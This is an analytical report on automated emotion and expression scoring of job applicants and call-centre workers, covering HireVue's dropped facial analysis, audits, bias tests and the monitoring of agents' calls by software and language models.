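Universities responded by training students to perform for the software. Duke University's economics department published a guide with typical questions and tips such as "Act natural, talk slowly!" One student at the University of Connecticut researched the system, used positive keywords and smiled widely throughout. She didn't get the job, and couldn't find out whether her score had played a part. HireVue told applicants that nobody could trick the system and that they should do what felt natural. Neither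 the students nor their universities could tell whether practising helped. If it did, the score partly measured who had access to coaching.

### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

On 6 November 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue. The commission enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and EPIC accused HireVue of both in its complaint, *In re HireVue*.

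The deception charge concerned HireVue's statement that it did not use "facial recognition", by which it meant that it did not identify people from their faces. EPIC pointed out that the commission had used the term more broadly, to include technology that analyses a face to predict expression or emotion. The two sides agreed that the software analysed expressions, as HireVue openly said, but disagreed about whether an applicant would take the denial in HireVue's narrow sense.

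To be unfair under the law, a practice must cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. EPIC argued that applicants lost privacy and job opportunities, that they had no way to opt out or meaningfully challenge a result, and that HireVue had not shown a legitimate purpose for collecting the data. It also cited the artificial intelligence principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, under which people should be able to understand and contest automated decisions. EPIC overstated the scale by attributing the assessments to "700-plus employers", which was the figure for the whole video platform.

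Much of this complaint would apply even if the scores were accurate. An applicant with a correct low score still couldn't see it, ask what had lowered it or apply to the same employer by another route. HireVue later removed facial analysis from its assessments, but this did not address the objection to secrecy.

### Two tests for bias

Booth and colleagues checked whether their own system treated women and men alike. Its hireability scores correlated moderately with the raters' scores (0.43), but its agreeableness scores barely correlated with theirs (0.03), so it was not useful for predicting that trait.

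They then imagined an employer who takes the top tenth. Ranking by the raters' scores selected 10 per cent of both the women and the men. Ranking by the software's scores selected 11 per cent of the women and 8 per cent of the men. American regulators use a "four-fifths rule", which treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of another group's as initial evidence of discrimination. The raters' scores passed this test, but the software trained on them failed, with a ratio of 0.70.

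That failure rests on small numbers, since the top tenth would have contained about 15 men, four fewer than equal rates would have given. Across the whole sample, the model also widened the average difference between women and men on hireability, from 0.11 standard deviations in the ratings to 0.37 in the predictions. The direction of the difference isn't predictable. An earlier study of mock interviews, which Booth and colleagues cite, found automated scores that favoured men.

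The researchers had not given the model anybody's gender, but it could pick up gender indirectly from cues such as vocal pitch. HireVue's assurance that its model "never notices" age, gender or race is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Developers can't correct the scores separately for each gender either, because the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids it.

Singhania and colleagues, who worked for Aspiring Minds, tried to avoid this problem when they designed their study. They collected 5,845 videos from 810 jobseekers, mostly in India, Britain and the United States, and recruited 31 raters from several ethnic groups. The raters judged outward behaviour rather than inner feelings. For example, they were asked whether an average viewer would agree that the applicant projected confidence, and they could answer that the video didn't show enough to judge. "Projected confidence" is a more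 accurate label than "confident", just as "perceived friendliness" would be more accurate than "friendly" for a call-centre agent.

The predictions of the models the researchers chose correlated at 0.65 to 0.68 with the raters' scores for positive emotion, confidence and engagement. Differences in error between women and men and between racial groups were small by the usual standard, though the racial difference in accuracy on confidence was borderline. When the researchers cut the bottom third of applicants, every group passed the four-fifths rule.

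That is a good result for fairness between groups, but it was measured against the raters' judgments, so prejudices the raters shared would not show up as errors. The team also removed raters who disagreed too much with the others, which makes the labels more consistent but may discard a minority's view of what confidence looks like. When they compared the software's scores with interview outcomes at three companies in India and China, they found correlations between 0.12 and 0.52, so the software could partly predict whom human interviewers would like. The researchers left whether it could predict job performance to future work.

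### Can software detect a lying applicant?

In a study from Taiwan, *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying*, Suen, Hung and colleagues (2024) report that software detects deceptive self-presentation from facial expressions and head movements far better than professional interviewers do.

The researchers recruited 121 people who had applied for real jobs at a Taiwanese company and its subsidiaries. Each had spent up to 15 minutes recording answers to five questions. The applicants then filled in a questionnaire about how they had presented themselves, which they were promised the employer would never see. The questionnaire covered honest tactics, such as promoting real achievements, and deceptive ones, such as inventing experience or hiding something damaging. "Deception" in this study means what applicants admitted on a five-point scale, and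 nobody checked whether their stories were true.

The model tracked 468 points on the face, 30 times a second, and learned to predict the questionnaire scores. The team then tested it on videos of 30 more applicants and asked 30 human resources professionals to judge three of the videos each.

| Who estimated the scores | Applicants | Correlation with applicants' own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The 121 used to develop it | 0.89 to 0.96 |
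| Software | 30 new applicants | 0.53 to 0.72 |
| Interviewers | The same 30 | −0.26 to 0.15 |

The paper's headline figures, 91 per cent of variance explained for honest tactics and 84 per cent for deceptive ones, come from the first row and are probably inflated. The researchers cut each interview into 11 five-minute clips, each starting a minute after the last, so neighbouring clips share four minutes of footage. They then divided the data at random into training and test sets. If they divided it by clip, as the description suggests, both sets contained nearly identical footage of the same people.

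The second row is the fairer test, and its result is still striking. But the sample was only 30 people, so a correlation of 0.53 is compatible with a true figure from about 0.2 to 0.75. The new applicants also came from the same company and recording platform. The software had been trained on 121 completed questionnaires, while the interviewers had no such training and hardly agreed with one another.

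The label is the harder problem for using this in hiring. An applicant who lies and then denies it on the questionnaire is labelled honest, so the model learns to find people who would admit to exaggerating. It may also be detecting temperament. In the same study, applicants whom another program rated as more neurotic and less extraverted reported making more things up. Software that relies on this connection would rate a nervous but truthful person as probably lying.

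A recruiter also can't tell from a score for the whole interview which statement to doubt. Suen and colleagues themselves recommend using the results only to guide follow-up questions, and informing applicants beforehand. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (Sakib, Rayasam and Dey, 2026) summarises earlier research in which both software and human raters struggled to detect this kind of deception. For now, calling an applicant's previous employer is a better way to check whether the applicant ran a project.

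### Compared with human interviewers

Suppliers can fairly reply that the alternative is a human interviewer, who can be biased. "People are rejected all the time based on how they look, their shoes," Larsen told Harwell. Leong and colleagues cite studies that support him, in which interviewers were less likely to hire older people, people they found unattractive and people of a different race from their own.

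The most useful comparison of software and human scoring so far is *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment with 3,296 applications for technology jobs in the United States. A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters independently scored 1,019 recorded interviews. Men made up 59 per cent of these applicants, 63 per cent of the quarter that recruiters scored highest, and 48 per cent of the quarter that the software scored highest. The software also put more Black and Hispanic applicants in its top quarter than the recruiters did.

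The recruiters' scores drifted over the working day, and their marks for later answers closely followed their mark for the first. Correlations between the first answer and later ones were above 0.8 for the recruiters, against roughly 0.5 for the software. A year later, Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn. The software's scores explained about 2 per cent of the variation in who had found a new job or role, and the recruiters' explained 0.6 per cent.

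Both figures are tiny, and getting a job isn't the same as being good at it. People usually get jobs by doing well in interviews, so the software may only have been better at predicting how they would do in other interviews. Still, on this evidence, a rejected applicant has little reason to prefer the recruiter's judgement to the software's.

But the software in this experiment scored only transcripts, while the recruiters, who did worse, could hear the applicants and in many cases see them. The result supports consistent scoring of what people say, but not of their faces or voices.

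In another 2026 study, *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, and human recruiters made the decisions in both cases. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025), and the main comparison covers 53,660 applications (*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, 2026). Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12 per cent more likely to receive an offer, and more of them started work and stayed. Jabarian and Henkel link this to more consistent interviews that drew out more relevant information, which doesn't require the software to judge anybody's mood.

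Many applicants also drop out of automated interviews before anyone scores them. In Avery's experiment, 85 per cent of applicants continued when they only had to confirm their interest, 68 per cent when they had to attend a live video call, and 40 per cent when they had to record their answers alone. Strong candidates dropped out too, and women slightly more often than men. In *Better Together* (2025), which tested longer AI-led interviews for real vacancies, only about a quarter of the people invited completed one.

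Because a model scores applicants consistently, a flaw in it affects every similar applicant, while a prejudiced interviewer affects only the applicants they meet. One 25-year-old in New York who applied for bank teller jobs told Harwell that he had eight HireVue interviews scheduled for the same day. Each employer's model might have been different, but if they shared a weakness, it would have affected him in all eight interviews.

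### South Korea and current products

Scoring applicants' expressions became an ordinary part of job applications in South Korea. In a story carried by the World Economic Forum (2020), Reuters reviewed a system that asked candidates to introduce themselves while it counted expressions of "fear" and "joy" and analysed their word choice. It then asked what they would do if they saw their boss buying a gift with the company card. According to The Sungkyun Times' *AI Job Interviews*, a domestic product, inAIR, had about 90 per cent of the market, and more than 600 companies and public bodies had adopted AI interviews by late 2021. The student newspaper describes an "impression evaluation" that checks for proper facial expressions and another evaluation that analyses unconscious habits.

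An industry grew up to coach applicants for these systems. In The Daily Star's *‘Smile with your eyes’*, a consultant in Seoul tells jobseekers to smile with their eyes rather than force it with their lips. He is teaching them to produce a Duchenne smile on demand, and an applicant who learns to do this will presumably score as more joyful, regardless of how they feel about the interview.

More recent products combine video with other tests. In 2025, SK C&C supplied an AI interview for public recruitment that analysed voice and video to assess expertise, communication and responses to situations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Public Recruitment Also Supported by AI*. Its software also prepared questions for the face-to-face interview that followed. AJP's *AI now essential in Korea's job market for both recruiters and applicants* cites a South Korean labour ministry survey in which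 four in five companies used AI somewhere in hiring, but that figure includes tools unrelated to interviews.

Another South Korean supplier, Muhayu, says the number of companies using its AI interviews tripled and candidate numbers rose more than sixfold, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Interviews No Longer Conducted by Humans*. Its interview evaluates applicants' attitude as well as the content of their answers. A related assessment estimates the chance of "post-hire maladjustment", or failure to settle into the job. To check whether that estimate is accurate, an employer would have to hire some of the people who scored badly.

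## Why did HireVue and other suppliers drop facial analysis, and what did they keep?

HireVue stopped building facial analysis into new assessments in early 2020, a few months after EPIC's complaint to the Federal Trade Commission. SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, gives the month as March. The company announced the change on 12 January 2021, together with the results of an audit it had commissioned.

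Some employers were probably still scoring faces on that day. HireVue's press release (2021) referred only to "new assessments", and older ones were still in use. The auditor was the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), dated 15 December, lists the removal of facial features from existing models as unfinished, because HireVue was removing them at each model's annual review. A model reviewed in February 2020, just before the change, could have gone on scoring faces until February 2021.

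HireVue does not seem to have published the date when it stopped using the last of these models. If no annual review ran late, it would have been in spring 2021. That September, HireVue's chief data scientist wrote in *The latest leap in Hirevue’s assessment technology* (Zuloaga, 2021) that the software used no visual analysis. But according to the same post, HireVue was still removing "non-language inputs", which could include video, from older models.

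### How much the face added

HireVue's public explanation was mainly statistical. Zuloaga (2021) wrote in *Industry leadership* that language analysis had improved so much that non-verbal data no longer added significant predictive power. This added power is usually called incremental predictive value, meaning how much a model's predictions improve when its developers add one kind of data to the data it already uses. A common measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in an outcome that the model accounts for. The incremental value of facial data is R² for words and face together minus R² for words alone.

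This can be close to zero even if the face predicts something by itself. Suppose that a score for applicants' words correlates at 0.5 with later job performance, and a score for their facial movements at 0.3. Squaring these gives 25 per cent of the variation for the words and 9 per cent for the face. If the two scores are unrelated, a model using both accounts for 34 per cent, so the face adds 9 percentage points. But people who give good answers may also smile more. If the two scores correlate at 0.6, the combined figure is

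R² = (0.5² + 0.3² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.16 / 0.64 = 0.25

Analysing the words alone gives exactly the same result, so analysing the face adds nothing. Zuloaga told SHRM that what people say and what their faces do often "align closely".

*HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021) reports that, by the company's figures, non-verbal data contributed about 0.25 per cent to a model's predictive power in most cases and 4 per cent for jobs with a lot of customer contact. "Non-verbal" probably includes tone of voice, in which case the face alone contributed even less.

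The figures came without a definition of predictive power, but they are small on any plausible reading. If a model's scores correlate at 0.50 with performance, a 4 per cent gain would raise the correlation to 0.54 if it means percentage points of R², or to 0.52 if it means a proportional improvement. An employer hiring thousands of reservations agents might still want that gain. A gain of 0.25 per cent would leave the correlation at 0.50 after rounding.

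HireVue's 2019 figure of up to 29 per cent can be consistent with this, because it described how much of the score came from the face, not how much the face added to accuracy. When words and face carry much of the same information, a model can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on its average accuracy. In the example above, a score that gives the face 30 per cent of the weight correlates with performance at 0.48, compared with 0.50 for words alone.

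A feature that adds practically nothing to accuracy across thousands of applicants can still greatly change the results for some of them. Suppose an applicant's answers score one standard deviation above average, but their face scores two below because of facial palsy. If the face carries 30 per cent of the weight, their overall score falls almost to the average, and they could miss out on an interview.

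### Science, money or pressure?

Kevin Parker, HireVue's chief executive at the time, was blunter than the press release. He told Wired that facial analysis had added some value for customers, but "it wasn't worth the concern" (*Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants*, 2021). He was weighing the feature's value against the concern it caused, which is consistent with three explanations: the science was weak, the feature had little commercial value, or critics had made it too much trouble to keep.

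HireVue never conceded that the science was weak. Zuloaga maintained that facial movements correlated with performance in some customer-facing jobs, where smiling might matter. If the company had come to see its face scores as invalid, it would also have had good reason to switch them off at once rather than wait for each model's annual review. The scientific objections were not new in 2020 either; HireVue had been selling the scores since 2014. Weak science probably contributed indirectly, by giving critics a strong case and by limiting how much facial analysis could add.

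Low commercial value explains more, including why HireVue was willing to give up a feature that EPIC's senior counsel, John Davisson, called a "keystone" of its marketing. It also fits the company's decision to drop tone-of-voice analysis in 2021, for which Zuloaga gave much the same statistical reason. But it doesn't fully explain why HireVue removed facial analysis from assessments for customer-facing jobs, where the company said it still helped. Those jobs, such as Hilton's call-centre posts, were an important use of the product.

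Outside pressure would help explain the timing. HireVue's press release called the removal proactive, but Parker told VentureBeat that it followed negative news coverage as well as an internal assessment (*What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*). The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian had also resigned from a HireVue advisory board before the decision. Pressure explains less well why HireVue gave up facial analysis in particular. EPIC had objected to secret scoring in general, and after the announcement EPIC (2021) pointed out that HireVue would go on analysing speech and intonation.

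The most likely explanation combines the last two. Better language software had made facial analysis nearly redundant just as critics were making it harder to defend. All the figures behind this account come from HireVue, though, and a supplier would find it easier to tell past customers that it no longer needs facial analysis than to tell them it never worked.

### What the audit covered

The press release quoted ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The endorsement carried weight because ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a well-known book on the harm algorithms can do.

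It applied to only one use of the product, the ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, including university students. These combined recorded answers with short games to score eight competencies, such as adaptability and dependability. The employer then invited the highest-ranked applicants to an in-person interview, rejected the lowest-ranked and sent those in between to a human reviewer.

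ORCAA's audit did not cover custom assessments, which predict an employer's own measures, such as sales or length of service. HireVue called the audited case "representative", but ORCAA warned that it was not necessarily common or representative of the company's business.

ORCAA conducted its audit in April and May 2020, mostly by reading HireVue's documentation and interviewing people with a stake in the system, including HireVue's own teams, a client, groups representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants, and a researcher on fairness in AI. The auditors did not examine the software's code or the data behind it, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021). Zuloaga told The Markup that HireVue had not restricted the auditors' access. The auditors also relied on the company's account of which fixes it had made.

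The audit's findings on accents were mostly about work still to do. HireVue had compared native with non-native English speakers but had not yet looked at regional accents. It was also working with a transcription supplier to find out how accents affected scores. Accents mattered more once HireVue dropped facial analysis, because a model that scores only a transcript depends entirely on that transcript being accurate.

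The finding on short answers is more troubling. HireVue's software referred about 5 per cent of videos to a human scorer because they contained too little for the model to work on. The rate differed between ethnic groups, and a main reason was that minority applicants more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers, then let the algorithm score them. This closed the gap in referral rates, but it took human scoring away from the people who had been getting it, and equal referral rates don't show that the new scores were fair to them. HireVue was considering a follow-up question, such as "Could you say more?", which would have dealt with the problem more directly.

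ORCAA's audit found that the models could predict the marks that trained raters would have given, but it did not test whether high scorers went on to do the job better. It recorded concerns about facial analysis, such as that applicants with head or face coverings would go to human review more often, without measuring how facial analysis had affected anyone's score.

A second audit, by the psychologist Richard Landers, examined validity in more depth. In the summary HireVue (2020) published, he reports an average correlation of 0.47 between interview scores and outcomes, across 20 studies with 83,569 people. That would be impressive for a hiring test, but the outcomes had only brief labels, such as "job performance" or "turnover", and Landers wanted much more detail about what they consisted of. He found no weakness that critically undermined HireVue's approach.

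Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's audit to get good press, which Parker disputed. No law required HireVue to commission the audit, and it did publish the report with its caveats. But a reader of the press release could easily have concluded that the auditors had cleared the whole system, when they had examined one version of it, mainly through conversation.

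### From face and voice to words

HireVue narrowed its inputs in two steps, and older models followed only as they came up for review.

| New interview models | Face | Voice (tone, pauses) | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before early 2020 | Scored | Scored | Scored |
| Early 2020 to September 2021 | Not scored | Scored | Scored |
| Since September 2021 | Not scored | Not scored | Scored |

HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes the current method. Software from another company, Rev.ai, transcribes the candidate's answer. A language model that HireVue has adapted to job interviews then turns the transcript into 768 numbers that represent its meaning in context. A statistical model converts those numbers into a score for one competency, on a scale from "novice" to "expert". HireVue has a separate statistical model for each of 19 competencies.

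All of them were trained on scores from human raters. Two or three people marked each answer against written descriptions of weak and strong performance, and HireVue reports an average correlation of 0.69 between the software's scores and the raters'. In 2020, Landers found that agreement among the raters was a little low for this kind of work, ranging from 0.48 to 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

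As Landers describes the process, these raters marked videos, so they could see an applicant smile or hear a hesitant voice. Their marks became the labels for a model that gets only the words. The model can't react to a new applicant's face, but it can learn to favour the kinds of wording used by people whose manner the raters liked. HireVue tries to limit this by training raters and penalising the model for score differences between demographic groups. It would be cleaner to have raters mark transcripts, so that nobody's face or voice could influence the labels.

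HireVue also kept scoring attitude and temperament after it dropped facial analysis. Its interview competencies in 2020 included composure, compassion and drive for results, and its 2025 statement still gives compassion as an example for nursing jobs. A recruiter may reasonably want to know whether a nurse is compassionate, but a transcript shows how somebody talks about caring for patients, which can differ from how they treat them.

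On balance, the move to words is an improvement. Applicants can understand that an employer is judging their answers, and they can prepare good ones without practising facial expressions. The field experiment by Avery and colleagues, in which software scored only transcripts, also supports this approach better than any comparable study supports scoring faces. Scoring words still has risks, because vocabulary can reflect education and social class. Zuloaga acknowledged to Wired that the company found bias by income or education harder to detect than bias by gender, race or age.

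Applicants who looked up what the software scored could find two different answers. One HireVue help page lists facial expressions, eye movements and voice tone among the things its assessment analyses. Another, nearly identical in places, states that "only language-based data is scored". Neither page has a date, so an applicant who found the first could not tell whether it was current. The second praises the accuracy of the current transcription provider, which suggests that HireVue wrote it after switching to Rev.ai in 2021 and that the first is out of date.

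The company's undated page *Our science* repeats that it does not use facial expressions or tone of voice. The page also describes a newer product, AI Interviewer, in which one AI agent holds the conversation and another scores it.

### Microsoft's withdrawal

Microsoft withdrew emotion scoring in 2022 and, unlike HireVue, gave scientific reasons. It announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that its Face service would no longer infer emotional states, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair or make-up. It cited privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions", and the inability to generalise the link between expression and feeling across uses, regions and populations. The last reason is close to what Barrett and colleagues concluded. Microsoft also warned that customers could use the scores to discriminate or unfairly deny people services.

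Microsoft's decision, too, followed outside criticism. *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for 'Responsible A.I.'* (Hill, 2022) reported that activists and academics had been objecting to such software for years. The two companies' reasons may have differed because they sold different products. HireVue sold a hiring score, so it could drop facial analysis and keep the product. Microsoft sold the emotion labels themselves to developers who could build almost anything with them, so it had no better component to point to and less control over the consequences.

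Microsoft closed emotion recognition to new customers on 21 June 2022 but let existing customers use it until 30 June 2023. It also kept the technology for some accessibility tools, including Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. There the software helps people who can't see facial expressions, and nobody's job depends on the result. The Face service still detected head position and facial landmarks, such as the corners of the mouth, so a determined developer could in principle use it to build an emotion classifier. Microsoft also still sells sentiment analysis of text, so it has moved away from inferring emotion from faces more than from scoring emotion in general.

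Zuloaga hoped that HireVue's decision would become an industry standard, but it has not. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* names Talview as another supplier that has scored faces in interviews, and SK C&C was still analysing applicants' videos in South Korea in 2025.

### The people already scored

Neither the press release nor Zuloaga's post of January 2021 offered to notify the million or more applicants already scored, rescore them or review any rejections. Applicants who read the news could not tell whether it mattered in their own case, because HireVue had not given them their scores.

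Where an employer still had the recordings, HireVue could have rescored the old answers with a model that used only words and listed the people who moved up a tier. Many of the jobs would have been filled by then, but an employer that hires year-round could have invited those people to apply again.

Applicants now have somewhat more information and choice. HireVue's 2025 statement describes a consent screen where they can refuse AI scoring and have a recruiter rate their answers instead. They may also receive a feedback report if the employer has turned that option on. Anyone who wants to challenge a decision has to go to the employer, because HireVue says it only supplies the tool. An applicant rejected in 2019 would therefore have to ask the employer to explain a HireVue score produced by a model that has since been retired.

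Some applicants sued over the collection of their data. One, who sued in 2022, complained that she still didn't know what had happened to her biometric data, according to Top Class Actions (2022). Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026) reports that three applicants dropped a proposed class action under Illinois's biometric privacy law in January 2026, two months after a judge refused to dismiss it.

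## How are call-centre workers scored on emotion?

Call centres marked their agents' calls long before they had software to do it. A supervisor or quality assessor would listen to a few recordings and mark each one against a checklist of questions, such as whether the agent greeted the customer and acknowledged their concern. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) says that typically less than 5 per cent of calls are checked this way. The head of an outsourcing firm, quoted in ITPro's *How viable is AI customer care?*, puts the figure at 1 to 3 per cent.

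Software can mark every call, so where the list includes friendliness or empathy, the employer can check an agent's emotional labour all day long.

### From a handful of calls to all of them

Some agents think this is fairer. In *Technologists Are Creating Artificial Intelligence to Help Us Tap Into Our Humanity*, Field interviewed Conor Sprouls, who takes 30 to 50 calls a day in MetLife's disability insurance department. Sprouls said that supervisors who choose calls at random may judge one agent on an easy call and another on a hard one.

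He is right about the luck, and we can calculate how much of it disappears. Suppose an agent's marks out of 100 vary from call to call with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of *n* calls then has a standard error (a typical chance error) of 10/√*n*. That is about 4.5 points for 5 calls and 0.3 points for 1,000 calls, which an agent like Sprouls handles in about five weeks.

But suppose the software also takes 3 points off every call because of the agent's accent. An average of 1,000 calls then includes the same 3-point penalty as an average of five. If two equally good agents both deserve an average of 80, and their employer pays a bonus to anyone averaging 78 or more, the agent with the accent will average 77 in the long run and fall short of the bonus.

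| Calls averaged | Typical chance error | Chance of a bonus, no penalty | Chance of a bonus, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 points | 67% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.3 points | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

When scores are based on five calls, the employer treats both agents badly. The first misses a deserved bonus a third of the time, and the second gets a bonus in about four periods out of ten, partly by luck. With 1,000 calls, the first agent always gets the bonus and the second almost never does. The second agent's score also looks more trustworthy, because it is based on so many calls.

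The calculation assumes that each call's score is independent of the others. But a computer failure can annoy a whole day's callers, so real averages take more calls to stabilise.

As with HireVue's interviews, an accent can affect the marks even if the software scores only a transcript, because the transcription program may make more mistakes with some accents. An employer with thousands of scored calls could check for this by having people mark some of the same calls and seeing whether the software gives lower marks than they do to agents with particular accents.

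### Prompts during the call

The best-known product, Cogito's software, advises agents during calls. Josh Feast and Alex "Sandy" Pentland, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded the company in 2007. Pentland theorised that people's voices carry signals of enthusiasm or distress apart from their words. The company first worked on detecting mental illness in war veterans, then turned to business customers. By 2019 more than three dozen American call centres had its software, according to Time.

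A Time reporter tried the software on a call with an executive who played a frustrated customer. It analysed tone, pitch, word frequency and hundreds of other features. The reporter first saw prompts to speak faster, then to finish the thought and ask an open-ended question. When the executive's voice became strained, a pink heart appeared, with advice to think about how the customer was feeling.

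The coffee cup that MetLife's agents see is one of these prompts. Emily Baker, a MetLife supervisor, told Field about an agent who tended to slouch late in the day, which made his voice lose force. When the cup appeared, he sat up and spoke with more energy. Rosalind Picard, who founded MIT's research group on affective computing, explained to Field that the software compares the agent's voice with his usual voice and with his colleagues' voices, so the cup is a response to how he sounds rather than how he feels.

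A wrong prompt does little harm if it appears only on the agent's screen. Cogito once flagged an agent and a customer for talking over each other when they were laughing together. The agent knew what had happened and could ignore the message.

*Sentio Ergo Sum*, Raicu's 2019 ethics case study, relays a New York Times report that the software at MetLife also counted the notifications after each call and added them to statistics for the supervisor. If an agent minimised the Cogito window, the program alerted the supervisor. Some agents liked the prompts, but others struggled to find out how to make the empathy message stop. Those agents had to satisfy the caller and also sound empathetic enough for the program, which may sometimes have required different words.

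MetLife's managers told Time that Cogito's data did not count toward employees' reviews, and Feast said it was not meant to punish anyone. Baker used her dashboard to look for problems across her team of about 17, such as long silences, and to coach people individually. Meredith Whittaker, then co-director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, worried that the data could justify firing or disciplining workers based on an assessment that neither they nor their managers could check.

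Both may be right. MetLife's assurance was about how managers used the figures in 2019, and an employer can change that policy without changing the software. Picard suggested a stronger safeguard, giving agents the data before their supervisors get it. She considers it unethical to show a manager an employee's empathy or energy levels first.

The agents Time and Field interviewed mostly found the tool helpful, and Sprouls pointed out that supervisors already received recordings of every call. The tool's effects sometimes extended beyond work. Another MetLife employee, Ashley Moore, told Time that after about a year her boyfriend noticed she spoke more directly at home, without the "extra fluff", and she didn't seem to mind the change.

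MetLife planned to expand from 1,200 users to more than 3,000. In October 2024, Verint, a large supplier of call-centre software, completed its purchase of Cogito, which had presented its speech analysis as a coach for agents. According to Mitchell (2024), in *Verint Acquires Cogito, Develops a Bot That Scores Live Customer Conversations*, Verint then also used the technology in a program that scores all calls as they happen, from more than 200 features of sound and wording.

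### Marks after the call

After a call ends, many newer systems give the transcript to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model answers the questions a quality assessor would have answered and can also write coaching notes.

Co-op Legal Services, part of the British grocery and funerals group, introduced a broadly similar system in 2026. It advises the public on wills, probate and estates, so some of its callers are recently bereaved. The Guardian reported on 8 October that the company was using AI from OpenAI to record and analyse these calls. *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) summarises the allegations, which came from a whistleblower. The system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call, gives the call a percentage score, and sends pass and fail marks to managers, who use them to analyse employees' performance.

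According to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026), the monitoring covered dozens of staff and had begun only a couple of months earlier, and the company also used the data to look for ways to increase sales. One employee said the monitoring was "different from occasionally being listened to for compliance purposes" because it covered every word.

The company rejected the whistleblower's description of the system as "oppressive and dystopian". It said reviewing all conversations helped it keep standards consistent, coach staff better and ensure that "empathy remains at the heart" of its service. It described the AI as a support tool, not a decision-maker. It also said it had received no formal complaints or grievances, that a recent staff survey contained no negative references to the system, and that it was confident of meeting its regulator's requirements.

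The lack of grievances after two months is weak evidence, particularly because staff may not want to complain about a system their managers have just bought. But the whistleblower's account doesn't show that anybody lost pay or a job because of a score. The company's reply suggests that at least some of the marking concerns how agents handle callers' feelings.

With fifty questions per call, even a 2 per cent error rate on each question would mean an average of one mistake per call. An agent who takes 20 calls a day would get about 20 wrong marks a day, some of them in the agent's favour, and no manager is going to look for them all.

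Mayilvaghanan and colleagues at Observe.AI, which supplies such systems, tested how stable the marks are. They altered copies of 3,000 real call transcripts in ways that shouldn't affect the marks. In some they changed the agent's name, for example from "John" to "Sathya". In others they made the agent more formal or polite, or replaced "I understand" with "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that". Sometimes they left the conversation unchanged and added a note, such as that the customer was angry. Another AI model checked that each altered transcript still meant the same thing.

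They gave the copies to 18 language models and counted how often a yes-or-no verdict changed. The rate ranged from 5.4 to 13.0 per cent. Information about an agent's earlier performance had the largest effect, changing up to 16.4 per cent of verdicts. An agent's past marks could change the mark for the next call even when the agent's words were the same. Larger models were generally more consistent, but the most accurate models weren't necessarily the fairest, and telling a model to be fair helped only a little.

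These rates count changes in either direction, and a language model can also give different answers to the same question, so the rates alone don't measure discrimination. Direction matters to an agent because changes that go both ways largely cancel out over 1,000 calls, while changes that usually go against people called Sathya have a similar effect to the accent penalty above. A buyer should ask the supplier for results by direction as well as the overall rate.

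Restaurants have begun to do something similar. In 2026, Burger King was testing a headset assistant, Patty, in 500 American restaurants and planned to offer it nationwide by the end of the year. Patty can detect phrases such as "please", "thank you" and "welcome". Burger King told reporters that it wanted to understand service patterns and coach staff, not to score workers for saying particular phrases. Counting how often someone says "thank you" requires no inference about emotion, but a manager could easily treat the count as a measure of friendliness.

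### When the customer's mood counts against the agent

Verint advertises real-time scores for "customer experience" and "employee experience" on every call. A customer score can help an agent who hasn't noticed that the caller is getting annoyed, or a company that wants to know which of its policies make people angry. If a manager averages the same scores by agent, they become a mark for the agent's work, which is much harder to justify.

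Much of a caller's mood comes from things that happened before the agent picked up, such as a rejected claim or half an hour on hold. Suppose the software scores callers' moods from 0 to 100. One agent handles complaints, and a typical caller starts at 30 and ends at 50. A colleague sells new policies to callers who typically start at 70 and end at 65. The colleague ranks 15 points higher on callers' mood at the end of the call, even though the first agent's callers rose by 20 points and the colleague's fell by 5.

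Scoring the change in a caller's mood would be fairer, and so would comparing only agents who take the same type of call. If the phone system distributes calls at random, differences between callers will mostly average out over a month, but not for an agent who always gets the complaints. An agent whose pay depends on callers' moods also has a good reason to transfer angry callers to somebody else.

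Budapest Bank in Hungary used one system for both customers and staff. *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a notice on the European Data Protection Board's website, contains the Hungarian data protection authority's own summary of the case. The bank recorded all its customer service calls, and every night software analysed the new recordings. It searched for keywords, estimated each customer's emotional state, and ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees then chose people from the list to ring back.

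Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) reports that the software also measured silences, interruptions, speed, volume and tone. The bank also used the results to rate the quality of its staff's work, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*.

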